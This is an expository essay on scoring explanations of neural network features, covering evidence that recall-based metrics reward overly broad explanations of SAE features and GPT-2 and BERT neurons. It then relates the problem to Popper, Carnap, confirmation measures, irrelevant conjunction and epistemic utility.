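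Every formula got the same verdict as it did with random additions. The score fell for 99.8% of neurons under F1, 99.6% under plain correlation and 0% under recall. Oikarinen and colleagues call the two sets of results essentially identical, though the share of neurons whose score fell rose from 0% to 64.5% under balanced accuracy and from 47% to 70% under top-and-random correlation.

The likely reason is that a real superclass often covers far more than twice as many images as the original class. One ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the images. Doubling that coverage lowers the balanced accuracy of a perfect explanation by 0.0005, which is below the cut-off. Expanding it to a superclass of ten equally large classes lowers balanced accuracy by 0.0045. That is enough to count as a fall, but it is tiny for an explanation that is wrong about nine out of ten images it covers. The F1 of the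 same explanation would drop from 1 to 0.18.

### Picking out the right explanation

A formula whose scores respond only weakly to breadth could still rank the right explanation first. In their second test, Oikarinen and colleagues took features with known functions and scored each one against every explanation in a list of candidates. They again used AUPRC to measure how well the scores separated correct pairings from incorrect ones. An AUPRC of 1 means that every correct pairing scored above every incorrect one, and guessing gives a result near 0.

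Averaged over ten settings, plain correlation scored highest (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), F1 (0.81), balanced accuracy (0.80), recall (0.67) and top-and-random correlation (0.66). Balanced accuracy is close to F1 on average, but results depend heavily on the list of wrong candidates, which the averages don't show. An ImageNet classifier provides the clearest comparison. In one setting, the features were 1,000 output neurons and the candidates were the names of their classes. In another, the researchers added 400 neurons for superclasses and included the superclass names as candidates.

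| Formula | Class names only | With superclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 0.999 | 0.437 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.999 | 0.746 |
| F1 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 1.000 | 0.940 |

When the candidates are only class names, no wrong candidate is a broader version of the right one, and even recall is nearly perfect. When superclasses are added, recall is almost useless, because a neuron for one breed of dog gets the same recall from the breed, "dog" and "animal". The GPT-2 settings resemble the first column, because the wrong candidates are other tokens. Balanced accuracy does slightly better than F1 there (0.98 against 0.96 for GPT-2 small). Validating a score on such a list would not reveal a bias towards broad explanations.

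Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this comparison, since output neurons may differ systematically from the hidden features people want to explain. They also consider passing their doubling and halving tests necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. Cosine similarity passes both, yet adding 1 to every activation of the bird features cut its result in the second test from 0.90 to 0.04. Adding a constant doesn't change what a feature responds to, so they recommend plain correlation instead.

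### High-scoring explanations on new sentences

The experiments described so far alter explanations that were correct. In 2023, Huang and colleagues instead examined machine-written explanations that had scored well. They drew 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 in GPT-2 XL that had an explanation with a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of OpenAI's release.

To find false positives, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases covered by the explanation, for each explanation, and to use each one in a sentence. A manual check found over 95% of these sentences valid. To find misses, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them.

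The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. One neuron's explanation was "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities", but the neuron fired on "themselves" in one sentence and not on "herself" in another. Another neuron, explained as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

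More than a third of the inputs that these explanations covered did not activate the neuron, even though the explanations were among the best of some 300,000. The recall of 0.50 is just as bad. It means the explanations also missed half of the inputs that did activate the neuron, so excessive breadth was not their only fault. Recall was probably low because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while half the texts behind the original scores came from the neuron's strongest activations, and an explanation can fit those but miss the weaker ones.

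The precision figure also comes from examples that GPT-3.5 chose, not from natural text. Each example counted equally, however common its phrase is in the corpus, so rare false positives weigh more than they would in natural text and common ones weigh less.

The 300 neurons all had original scores between 0.8 and 1. Among them, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, which suggests that a user can't use the scores to pick out the better explanations within this top group. Simulation scores may still be informative across the whole range, because a correlation is harder to detect in such a narrow part of it.

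Huang and colleagues attribute the high scores to top-and-random sampling, because only five of the ten texts used for each score were random. In their example, a neuron fires only on "2000" but is explained as "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%. The explanation would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though its precision is 0.50 on a test that gives both years equal weight.

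### Regular expressions as ground truth

Dugan and colleagues ran a similar check on SAE features from their detectors of AI-written text. They asked language models to turn the descriptions into regular expressions (patterns a computer can match exactly) and used these to measure precision and recall. About half the descriptions had an F1 of at least 99.5%. The rest were too broad, to varying degrees.

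This is the most direct evidence on how common broad descriptions are among current SAE features, but it is limited. Dugan and colleagues call the check informal, ran it on a subset of features, and don't report the subset's size or the precision of the worse half. Their features are also unusually easy to describe. Many of the most predictive ones fire on a single word or on punctuation, such as "the word 'thorough'" or a closing parenthesis followed by a period. Features for topics or tone are harder to turn into a pattern, and the check doesn't show how well their descriptions would do.

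Dugan and colleagues also describe a cause of broad explanations that no scoring formula can fix. Suppose a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the dataset contains "Tom" only in that position. The explainer will probably write "the word 'Tom'", and this description will get a perfect score, even with F1 over the whole dataset, because the feature fires on every "Tom" in the dataset.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning about relying on a single dataset. It examined the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an older language model. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked what a song means. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across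 four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten lists, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences, so they were not imagining the patterns. But they also found one in 82% of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of neurons. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a feature stands for that pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues give another reason for the illusion, which is that looking only at strongly activating inputs measures recall.

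### Features with unexplained exceptions

Some features score well although no natural description would fit them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using explanations. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and measured the share of new texts that also activated the feature, which they call the feature's sensitivity. This is in effect the precision of an ideal explanation, one that covers everything indistinguishable from the activating examples and nothing else.

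Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with about a million features for the model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. In a blind check, human raters judged 79% of the texts that did not activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the activating examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did. For these 82 features, even the best short description of the activating examples would cover many inputs on which the feature is inactive. The true share could be higher, because they excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when they shortened the texts.

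They also found that average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features. This fits Gao and colleagues' expectation that overly broad explanations become a bigger problem as the number of features grows, though the finding is about the features, not the explanations people write for them.

An expert using *DECODE*, a system by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) for diagnosing failed explanations, found a good example of such an exception. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. An explanation like "words that begin with 'sta'" is then too broad because it includes one common word that it shouldn't. The expert noticed this only because the system showed the two features side by side.

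In the main study, three experts sorted all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9b into five categories. Two of these are relevant to breadth because they cover explanations that omit something the activating examples share, either a surface pattern, such as a word ending, or a context, such as a topic. The explanation "the word 'stop'" would belong here, since it leaves out the word before "stop". The experts put between 5% and 9% of features in these two categories.

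That range is only a rough guide. Each expert gave a final category to about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. On a reference set of 233 features, the classifier's labels had an average F1 across categories of only 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the manual labels. Kim and colleagues also didn't measure how many extra inputs the incomplete explanations covered.

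When they replaced the experts with a rule based on thresholds, the rule classed 58% of the features with no coherent pattern in the reference set as well explained. But the rule was lenient, since an average score of 0.35 was enough to pass and Kim and colleagues give 0.5 as the level of random guessing. The result therefore reflects the choice of threshold at least as much as any weakness in the scores.

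*SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a model trained to write explanations, describes two features whose existing labels were far too general. Neuronpedia labelled one as being about web development instructions, but the feature responds to the programming language Dart, and texts written from the label did not activate it. A baseline label for the other was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases were chosen to show the strengths of the paper's method, so they don't indicate how common such labels are.

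### Vague wording

These studies all deal mainly with overly broad explanations, and their designs remove most of the effect of vague wording. Oikarinen and colleagues used dataset labels, which settle in advance whether an explanation covers an input. Huang and colleagues discarded ambiguous sentences. Turning a description into a regular expression means choosing one reading when the description may allow several. For example, one description from Dugan and colleagues covers "seem" or "seems" when it expresses an opinion about a paper, so whoever writes the regular expression has to decide what counts as an opinion. Kim and colleagues assume that explanations are legible and don't assess their wording separately.

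The closest evidence to a measurement is a remark by Tian and colleagues. In early trials, they added machine-written descriptions to the prompt that asked for similar texts, and the new texts activated the features less often. After inspecting samples, they attributed this to descriptions that were "sometimes overly general and imprecise". They give no figures and don't separate generality from imprecision. Separating them would require giving scorers a precise explanation and a vaguely worded version of it, on the same inputs, then comparing the scores and how often the scorers agree about what each version covers.

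## Why is a claim that says more less probable?

Recall cannot fall when an explanation covers more inputs, because enlarging a set never makes a random draw less likely to land in it. For the same reason, adding to any claim can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Anyone who judges claims by probability alone will therefore prefer those that say least.

### The trade-off

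One claim, A, *entails* another, B, if B is true in every possible case in which A is true. "The next throw of this die will be a six" entails "the next throw will be even". The cases in which B is true then split into those in which A is true as well and those in which it isn't, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

The last term can't be negative, so P(A) is at most P(B). For the die, the equation is 1/2 = 1/6 + 1/3, where 1/3 is the chance of a two or a four.

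No evidence can make A more probable than its consequence B. The equation still holds if every probability in it is conditional on some observation e, so P(A | e) is at most P(B | e) for any e. Someone who wants only high probability can therefore keep weakening a claim, and its probability will never fall. They can end up with "the next throw will be a number from one to six", which has a probability of 1 but gives no information about the result.

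The rule ranks two claims only if one entails the other, so it doesn't rank "a six" against "an odd number", for example. A longer sentence doesn't always make a stronger claim, since "a five or a six" is longer than "a six" but rules out less.

### Popper's case against high probability

Karl Popper concluded in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, first published in German in 1934) that high probability is the wrong goal for a scientific theory. He defined a theory's *empirical content* as the class of its potential falsifiers, the possible observations that would contradict it. Theory A has more content than theory B if every observation that would contradict B would also contradict A, and some would contradict only A. A is then also easier to refute and logically less probable.

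His example starts with a conceivable law of astronomy, "all orbits of heavenly bodies are circles". Replacing "heavenly bodies" with "planets" makes the law less *universal*. Replacing "circles" with "ellipses", of which circles are a special case, makes it less *precise*. Either change produces a law that follows from the original and has fewer potential falsifiers. A comet on an elongated elliptical orbit would refute the original law, but not "all orbits of planets are circles" or "all orbits of heavenly bodies are ellipses". Neither of these weaker laws entails the other, so they can't be ranked.

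The economist John Maynard Keynes had made the same observation in 1921, and Popper called his statement of it perfectly accurate. Keynes used probability to measure how well evidence supports a generalisation. Popper objected that the best generalisation would then be the one that goes as little as possible beyond what people have already observed, and that it would be hard to see why anyone should generalise at all. Keynes also thought it made no difference whether somebody proposed a hypothesis before or after examining the cases that fit it. Popper thought it mattered a great deal, because a theory proposed beforehand can fail.

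Popper (1962), in *Science*, the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, traces this view to Vienna in 1919. He once described to the psychologist Alfred Adler a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately explained it by the theory, although he had never seen the child. Popper came to think that such theories could explain any behaviour. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child both act from feelings of inferiority. The first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Followers of the theory saw confirmations everywhere, but each one showed only that the theory could be applied to the case.

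Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Astronomers could check this, and before Einstein everybody would have expected a different result. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one we would have expected to fail if we had not known the theory.

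Popper treated vague wording as a way to avoid the risk of refutation. He said astrologers made their prophecies so vague that they could explain away any result that would have refuted a more exact prediction. Supporters of a precise theory can protect it in the same way by reinterpreting it after a failed test, and Popper thought Marx's followers had done this with his theory of history. He proposed that people agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. He didn't think untestable ideas were worthless, since many scientific theories had grown out of myths, but he thought evidence could not support such ideas.

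A large number of favourable cases does not make up for a low risk of being refuted. People have seen black crows far more often than they have precisely measured the electron's charge. Popper still considered the physicist Robert Millikan's value for that charge better supported than "all crows are black", because the tests of Millikan's value were more severe.

### Putting a number on content

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, proposed ways to measure how much a sentence says. Their article *Semantic Information* (Bar-Hillel and Carnap, 1953) followed a year later. Their starting point is close to Popper's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* explains, the content of a sentence is the set of possible worlds in which it is false. The size of that set depends on a probability that each sentence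 has before any evidence comes in, and there are two ways to express it:

cont(h) = 1 − P(h)

inf(h) = −log₂ P(h)

The second measure is in bits. A claim with a probability of one half has one bit of content, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel illustrate their theory with a census of three people, a, b and c, which records only each person's sex and whether they are young or old. Each person falls into one of four groups, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. The table gives all 64 the same probability.

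| Claim | Results it allows | Probability | cont | inf, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is male or female | 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a is female | 32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a is a young man and b a young woman | 4 | 0.063 | 0.94 | 4 |
| A full description of all three people | 1 | 0.016 | 0.98 | 6 |

The full description settles two more yes-or-no questions than the claim above it, so it has two more bits, but its cont is only 0.05 higher. Bits also add up when claims are independent. "a is female" and "b is female" have one bit each and two bits together. Each has a cont of 0.5, but the combined claim has a cont of 0.75, not 1.

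A score that rewarded content without checking it against evidence would reward contradictions. A contradiction allows none of the 64 results, so it has a cont of 1 and infinitely many bits of information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this consequence because information in their sense does not have to be true. Rewarding only probability would be no better, since it would reward empty truths.

A claim's content in bits also depends on the probabilities we start with. Suppose we know only that a cube's edges are at most two metres long. If all lengths are equally probable, "the edge is under one metre" has a probability of 1/2, or one bit of content. If all volumes up to eight cubic metres are equally probable, the same claim has a probability of 1/8, or three bits. Popper argued that we cannot choose between such scales by logic alone. If one claim entails another, however, the first has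 at least as much content as the second whatever probabilities we start with.

### High probability and raised probability

"The evidence confirms the claim" can mean two things. In the *absolute* sense, the claim is probable given the evidence, so P(h | e) is high. In the *incremental* sense, the evidence has made the claim more probable than it was, so P(h | e) is greater than P(h). Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) used "degree of confirmation" for the absolute probability but defined "confirmed by" as a rise in probability, which Popper attacked as a contradiction. Kuipers's *Quantitative Confirmation, and Its Qualitative Consequences* (1999) reports that Popper's arguments persuaded even Carnap, who wrote in a new foreword that the genuine degree of confirmation should depend on the increase in probability.

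One of Popper's examples shows how much the two senses can differ. A counter is blue, green, red or yellow, each with probability 1/4, and we learn that it is not yellow.

| Claim | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counter is blue | 0.25 | 0.33 | +0.08 |
| The counter is not red | 0.75 | 0.67 | −0.08 |

"Blue" entails "not red", so it is more specific and must be less probable, both before and after the evidence. A ranking by absolute probability therefore puts "not red" above "blue", even though the evidence supports "blue" and counts against "not red".

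Popper also showed that evidence can support a specific claim without supporting any of its parts. He divided the claim that the counter is blue into two parts, "blue or green" and "blue or red", which are both true only if it is blue. If we learn that the counter is blue or yellow, the probability of each part stays at 1/2, but the probability of "blue" doubles from 1/4 to 1/2. Testing the parts of a description separately could therefore miss support for the whole.

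There are several ways to measure the increase in probability, including the difference, P(h | e) − P(h), and the ratio, P(h | e) ÷ P(h), both of which Kuipers discusses. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is the gain in bits. A claim gains most when the evidence proves it and P(h | e) reaches 1. The difference is then 1 − P(h), which is cont, and the gain in bits is −log₂ P(h), which is inf. A claim's content is therefore the most it can gain. A claim that was 95% probable can gain at most 0.05, or 0.07 bits, while one that was 1% probable can gain up to 0.99, or 6.6 bits. The less probable claim gains the full amount only if the evidence proves it, and if it is false, tests may well lower its probability.

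### Popper's measure of corroboration

Popper wanted a number for how well a hypothesis has stood up to tests, and called it the *degree of corroboration*. He considered the exact formula unimportant so long as it met certain conditions. The simpler of his two main versions is

C(h, e) = [P(e | h) − P(e)] ÷ [P(e | h) + P(e) − P(h and e)]

Popper's degree of corroboration is −1 if the evidence refutes the hypothesis and 0 if the evidence is irrelevant to it. Its highest possible value for a hypothesis h is 1 − P(h), which is the content of h, and a logical truth always gets 0.

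The measure also depends on how surprising the evidence was. Suppose the hypothesis is that a die landed on six, and somebody who has seen the die gives us a hint. "It is a five or a six" gives a corroboration of 0.57, "it is even" gives 0.38, and "it is not a two" gives only 0.10. All three hints must be true if the hypothesis is, but "it is not a two" was very likely to be true anyway.

Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, objects that the measure does not reward bold hypotheses. If P(e | h) and P(e) stay the same, C rises with the prior probability of the hypothesis, so a bolder hypothesis scores lower for the same success. The next table shows this for "a six" and the weaker claim "a five or a six".

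| Evidence | Claim | Before | After | Difference | Ratio | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more | A six | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Four or more | A five or a six | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.43 |
| Even | A six | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Even | A five or a six | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both claims entail "four or more", so the ratio is the same for both, while the difference and Popper's measure are higher for the weaker one. When the evidence is "even", all three measures are higher for "a six", because only that claim makes an even number more likely. Earman and Salmon give a similar example from physics in a textbook chapter. A gas fills one cubic foot at a pressure of one atmosphere and half a cubic foot at two. These measurements fit Boyle's law, which makes volume inversely proportional to pressure, but they also fit a straight line. At three atmospheres,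 Boyle's law predicts a third of a cubic foot and the line predicts zero. Only a measurement on which the hypotheses disagree can favour one over the other.

Sprenger also proves that the problem extends beyond Popper's formula. No measure based on how strongly hypothesis and evidence raise each other's probability can reward both predictive success and content if it also meets a few plausible conditions. One of these is that adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis must not increase its corroboration, and Popper had a similar reason for letting C rise with prior probability. A measure can still reward a bolder claim for predicting the evidence better, but a bonus for boldness itself would conflict with other things we want from the measure.

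Rowbottom (2013), in *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)*, raises a different objection. Popper argued that a universal law has a logical probability of zero, whatever the evidence, because it makes a claim about an unlimited number of cases. Rowbottom shows that Popper's measure of corroboration is then inapplicable to such laws, and that his definition of testability as content has a similar problem. If every law has a probability of zero, they all have a cont of 1, so cont cannot be used to distinguish a bold law from a cautious one.

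Popper foresaw part of the difficulty. The usual definition of P(e | h) divides by P(h), so it fails when P(h) is zero. He devised axioms that give P(e | h) a value even then. If a law entails the evidence, for example, that value is 1. Kuipers also accepts that evidence can support a hypothesis with zero probability, and cites several authors, himself included, who reject Popper's argument that laws must have zero probability. The dispute matters less for a claim about a finite collection of cases, because such a claim can have a small but positive probability.

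Bayesians, who treat learning as updating probabilities, reply to Popper that incremental confirmation already provides what he was looking for. If P(h) is above zero, evidence makes h more probable exactly when h makes the evidence more probable, so C is positive whenever the difference measure is, and only then. Kuipers concludes that Popper's theory is roughly Bayesian, close to the difference measure but allowing hypotheses of zero probability.

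This reply seems right about the arithmetic, but it leaves out two things Popper cared about. He allowed C to count as corroboration only if the evidence came from a sincere attempt to refute the hypothesis, and a formula for probabilities can't be used to check whether it did. He also held, as Sprenger explains in *Confirmation and Induction*, that corroboration could guide practical preferences between hypotheses, but that observations never make a universal hypothesis probable. One can accept his demand for serious tests without sharing his doubts about probability.

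### Three readings of a feature explanation

It is tempting to conclude that a broad explanation of a feature has little content, but this depends on what the explanation claims. Let X be the set of inputs it covers. The claim could be any of these:

- The feature is active *only* on X. An active input outside X refutes this.
- The feature is active on *every* input in X. An inactive input inside X refutes this.
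- The feature is active on *all and only* the inputs in X. An error of either kind refutes this.

As X grows, the "only" claim ("all active inputs are in X") gets weaker because it is less precise, just as Popper's law about the orbits of planets gets weaker when "ellipses" replaces "circles". The "every" claim ("all inputs in X are active") gets stronger because it covers more inputs, just as Popper's law gets stronger when "heavenly bodies" replaces "planets". The "all and only" claim is risky whatever the size of X, because it specifies for every input whether the feature is active and so allows just one pattern of activity.

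We can compare the amounts using the "stop" example, which has 10,000 windows and a base rate of 1%. Suppose that, before reading the explanation, we give each window a 1% chance of being active, independently of the others. Correctly calling a window active then provides 6.64 bits, and correctly calling one inactive provides 0.0145 bits. The table gives the content of each reading in bits.

| Explanation | Windows in X | "Only" | "Every" | "All and only" |
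|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: "stop" after "don't" | 50 | 144 | 332 | 476 |
| Specific: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 144 | 664 | 808 |
| Broad: the word "stop" | 400 | 139 | 2,658 | 2,797 |
| Vacuous: English text | 10,000 | 0 | 66,439 | 66,439 |

The totals are much too high for real text, where windows that share a word tend to be active together. But the order in the "only" and "every" columns doesn't depend on assuming that windows are active independently, because each set in the table contains the one above it and entailment fixes the order. In the last column, the order depends on the probabilities, because two different "all and only" claims contradict each other and so neither entails the other. The larger set is the bolder claim here because activity is rare.

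On the "all and only" reading, then, "English text" is the boldest explanation in the table. It is also badly wrong, but recall does not detect this because it tests just the "only" claim, and the claim that the feature fires only on English text rules nothing out. Recall therefore favours broad explanations, while precision, which tests the "every" claim, favours narrow ones.

A score should therefore not penalise an explanation merely for covering many inputs. Some features are active on a large share of tokens, and a broad explanation of such a feature can be both bold and correct. The score should test each explanation against the "all and only" claim but allow some exceptions, since even the specific explanation fails that claim if taken strictly.

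Vague wording also reduces an explanation's content. "The word 'stop', specifically in negative phrases" could cover about 100 windows or all 400. If a rater may choose between these readings after seeing where the feature fired, the explanation means only "one or the other", which is at least as probable as either reading. A single choice between two equally probable readings loses only one bit. But if the rater can choose separately for each of the 300 disputed windows, the explanation rules out nothing in any of them. If each of those windows was a toss-up beforehand, this loses 300 bits compared with a precise explanation.

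Raters who see the activations can fit an explanation to them, as Adler could fit his theory to a case once he knew its details. Hiding the activations from scorers prevents this. Popper's rule was to agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation, so someone has to decide which inputs the explanation covers before anyone looks at the activations.

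## When is extra detail worth having?

A specific claim can be wrong in more ways than a general one, but adding something irrelevant also makes a claim more specific. For example, "the feature fires on French text and the moon is made of cheese" is more specific than "the feature fires on French text", but it isn't a better explanation. A score that rewards detail therefore needs a way to avoid rewarding irrelevant additions.

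### Irrelevant conjunction

Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction, and it is older than Bayesian theories of confirmation. On a simple view, evidence confirms every hypothesis that entails it. "The feature fires on all French text" entails that the feature will fire on the next French text, and so does the version with the moon, so a success would confirm both. Earman and Salmon, in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, show that Bayesians have the same problem, because evidence that follows from a hypothesis H also raises the probability of H combined with almost any other claim X. They reply that the evidence need not make X itself more probable, and that it raises the probability of H alone more than that of H and X together.

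Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, extend the second reply to evidence that H makes likely but does not entail. They call X irrelevant if adding it to H does not change how strongly we expect the evidence, so that P(E | H and X) = P(E | H). It then follows that

P(H and X | E) − P(H and X) = P(X | H) × [P(H | E) − P(H)]

The combined claim gains only a fraction of what H gains, equal to the probability of the idle addition given H. But this result depends on how we measure the gain. Suppose "fires on French text" has a 10% chance of being true, which a successful test would raise to 50% and a failed one would lower to 2%. Suppose also that the claim about the moon has a 1% chance, independent of everything else.

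| Measure | Success, French | Success, French and moon | Failure, French | Failure, French and moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability afterwards | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Difference | +0.40 | +0.004 | −0.08 | −0.0008 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 5.0 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Ratio | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Z | +0.44 | +0.004 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The likelihood ratio is P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H). Under both this measure and the difference measure, adding the clause about the moon reduces the credit for a success, as Hawthorne and Fitelson wanted. Under the ratio measure, the clause has no effect. The gain in bits is the logarithm of the ratio measure, so a score in bits does not penalize idle clauses either.

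Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, noticed that the measures that handle success well mishandle failure. Adding irrelevant claims to a hypothesis that has failed a test shrinks the difference from −0.08 to −0.0008 and moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1, its neutral value, so the failure counts less against the longer hypothesis. Crupi and Tentori imagine a Dr. Cheap who uses this to protect a failed hypothesis, and a colleague who objects that the added claims do nothing to make the evidence less surprising. They show that each of eight standard measures gives the wrong result for either success or failure.

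Their solution is the measure Z. After a success, Z is the share of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence has covered, here 0.40 ÷ 0.90. After a failure, it is the share of the distance down to zero that the evidence has covered. Under Z, adding the moon reduces the credit for a success but leaves the penalty for a failure unchanged. Crupi and Tentori object to letting irrelevant additions dilute both credit and penalty, because evidence that refutes H outright also refutes "H and X" outright, so both should get the worst possible score.

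Z has the right pattern for scoring explanations because padding lowers the score after a successful test and does not reduce the penalty after a failed one. But even under Z, a test on French text counts as slight support for an unrelated sentence about the moon.

### Support for every part

In *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, Gemes argues that raising a claim's probability is not enough to confirm it. In his example, June's daughters Laura and Sophie have taken the bar exam, and her secretary remembers only that either Laura passed or Sophie failed. If each daughter had an independent 50% chance of passing, this news raises the probability that both passed from 1/4 to 1/3. But it lowers the probability that Sophie passed from 1/2 to 1/3, so June has little reason to be relieved.

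Gemes says that evidence *really confirms* a hypothesis only if it raises the probability of the hypothesis and of every part of its content. The French test fails this condition for the claim that mentions the moon, because it does not change the probability of the part about the moon.

It is hard to say what counts as a part of a hypothesis H. If every consequence of H counts, hardly any evidence can really confirm anything. One consequence of H is "H or not E", and learning E always makes this less probable unless it makes H certain. Earman and Salmon describe how Popper and David Miller used the same consequence in 1983 to argue that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond that evidence. Richard Jeffrey replied that they had picked the wrong part. For "the feature fires on all French text", the part that goes beyond a test is surely the claim about French text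 nobody has tested.

Gemes's definition agrees with Jeffrey's reply. A consequence of H is a *content part* only if we can word it so that H implies no stronger claim built from the same basic sentences. "H or not E" fails this test because H is stronger and uses no new basic sentences. "The moon is made of cheese" passes. The definition also excludes "blue or green" as a part of "blue". Popper's counterexample, in which evidence supported "blue" but neither of two weaker claims, therefore does not count against the definition.

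This definition lets Gemes separate real confirmation from what he calls *content-cutting*, where the evidence proves one part of a claim without supporting the rest. Seeing a black raven named Abe raises the probability of the claim that Abe is black and all other ravens are pink, but only because it proves the part about Abe. It gives us no reason to expect pink ravens.

The definition cannot determine which evidence really confirms which claim. Gemes acknowledges that this depends on the probabilities we start with and that he is not trying to answer sceptics about induction. For features the problem is less severe, because we can usually run the network on more text and check the untested part of a claim directly.

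### Idle clauses and long lists

A clause added to a feature explanation can have no effect on its score. Suppose the label "French text" becomes "French or Haitian Creole text", and the test contains no Haitian Creole. A scorer who reads both labels consistently will make the same predictions on every test item, so both labels will get the same recall, F1 and correlation. The added clause may still be false, and an auditor who later looks for Haitian Creole will rely on it.

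A narrowing clause can also leave a label's predictions on the test unchanged. "French text in formal language" makes the same predictions as "French text" if all the French in the test is formal. In either case, Gemes's condition suggests judging each clause of the label separately. A clause is supported only if some evidence bears on it, so the test needs items on which removing the clause would change the prediction.

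Long lists cause a different problem. An explainer who has seen 20 active windows could list a distinctive phrase from each. The list would fit all 20 perfectly, but this is content-cutting, like the claim about Abe and the pink ravens, and gives no reason to expect the list to fit the next window. A pure list fails quickly on fresh examples because it misses most of the new active windows. But fresh examples, however many, may never expose an idle clause if they all come from the same collection and it contains no Haitian Creole.

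### A price for truth and a price for content

Another approach is to decide how much truth we would give up for more information. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a way to do this in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), which treats choosing an answer as a decision problem where only truth and information have value. An answer's value on these terms is its *epistemic utility*.

Levi's method starts from a question and a list of complete answers to it, exactly one of which is true. As Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, explains, the potential answers are combinations of these, such as "the first or the second". Let n be the number of complete answers and [p] the number that answer p leaves open. According to Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, Levi's formula for the expected value of p comes down to

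P(p) − q × [p] ÷ n

The person's boldness is q, a number between 0 and 1. Each possibility left open lowers the score by q ÷ n, so a possibility is worth keeping open only if its probability is higher than q ÷ n.

Dorst and Mandelkern have a different formula for the same trade-off. They give every false answer a value of 0, and a true one a value that grows with the share Q of complete answers it rules out. The expected value is

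P(p) × J^Q

where J is at least 1 and measures how much the person values information. If J is 1, only probability counts. The larger J is, the more a specific answer can gain.

Their example is a man called Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Based on earlier applicants with the same choice, the probability that he picks Yale is 38%, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. The table gives the expected value of four answers under each formula, with the best value in each column in bold.

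| Answer | Probability | Levi, q = 0.4 | Levi, q = 1 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.48 | **0.18** | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Any of the four | 1.00 | **0.60** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under Levi's rule, a cautious person (q = 0.4) gives the answer that rules out nothing and is certain to be true. The boldest person the rule allows answers "Yale or Harvard". Nobody answers just "Yale", because Harvard's 30% probability is above 25%, the highest possible threshold for ruling out an option. Dorst and Mandelkern think "Yale" is a perfectly reasonable guess, and it scores best when J is above 10.25.

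The two formulas differ here because Levi's limits the weight given to information. If q is at most 1, every true answer is worth more than every false one, even a true answer that carries no information. Dorst and Mandelkern get the same result by giving all false answers the same low value, so J needs no upper limit. They also object to how Levi's formula ranks answers that are not the best. A person with q above 0.76 who is asked whether Latif will go to Yale would have to rate "yes" below zero. A contradiction such as "he will and he won't" gets zero, so it would count as the better guess.

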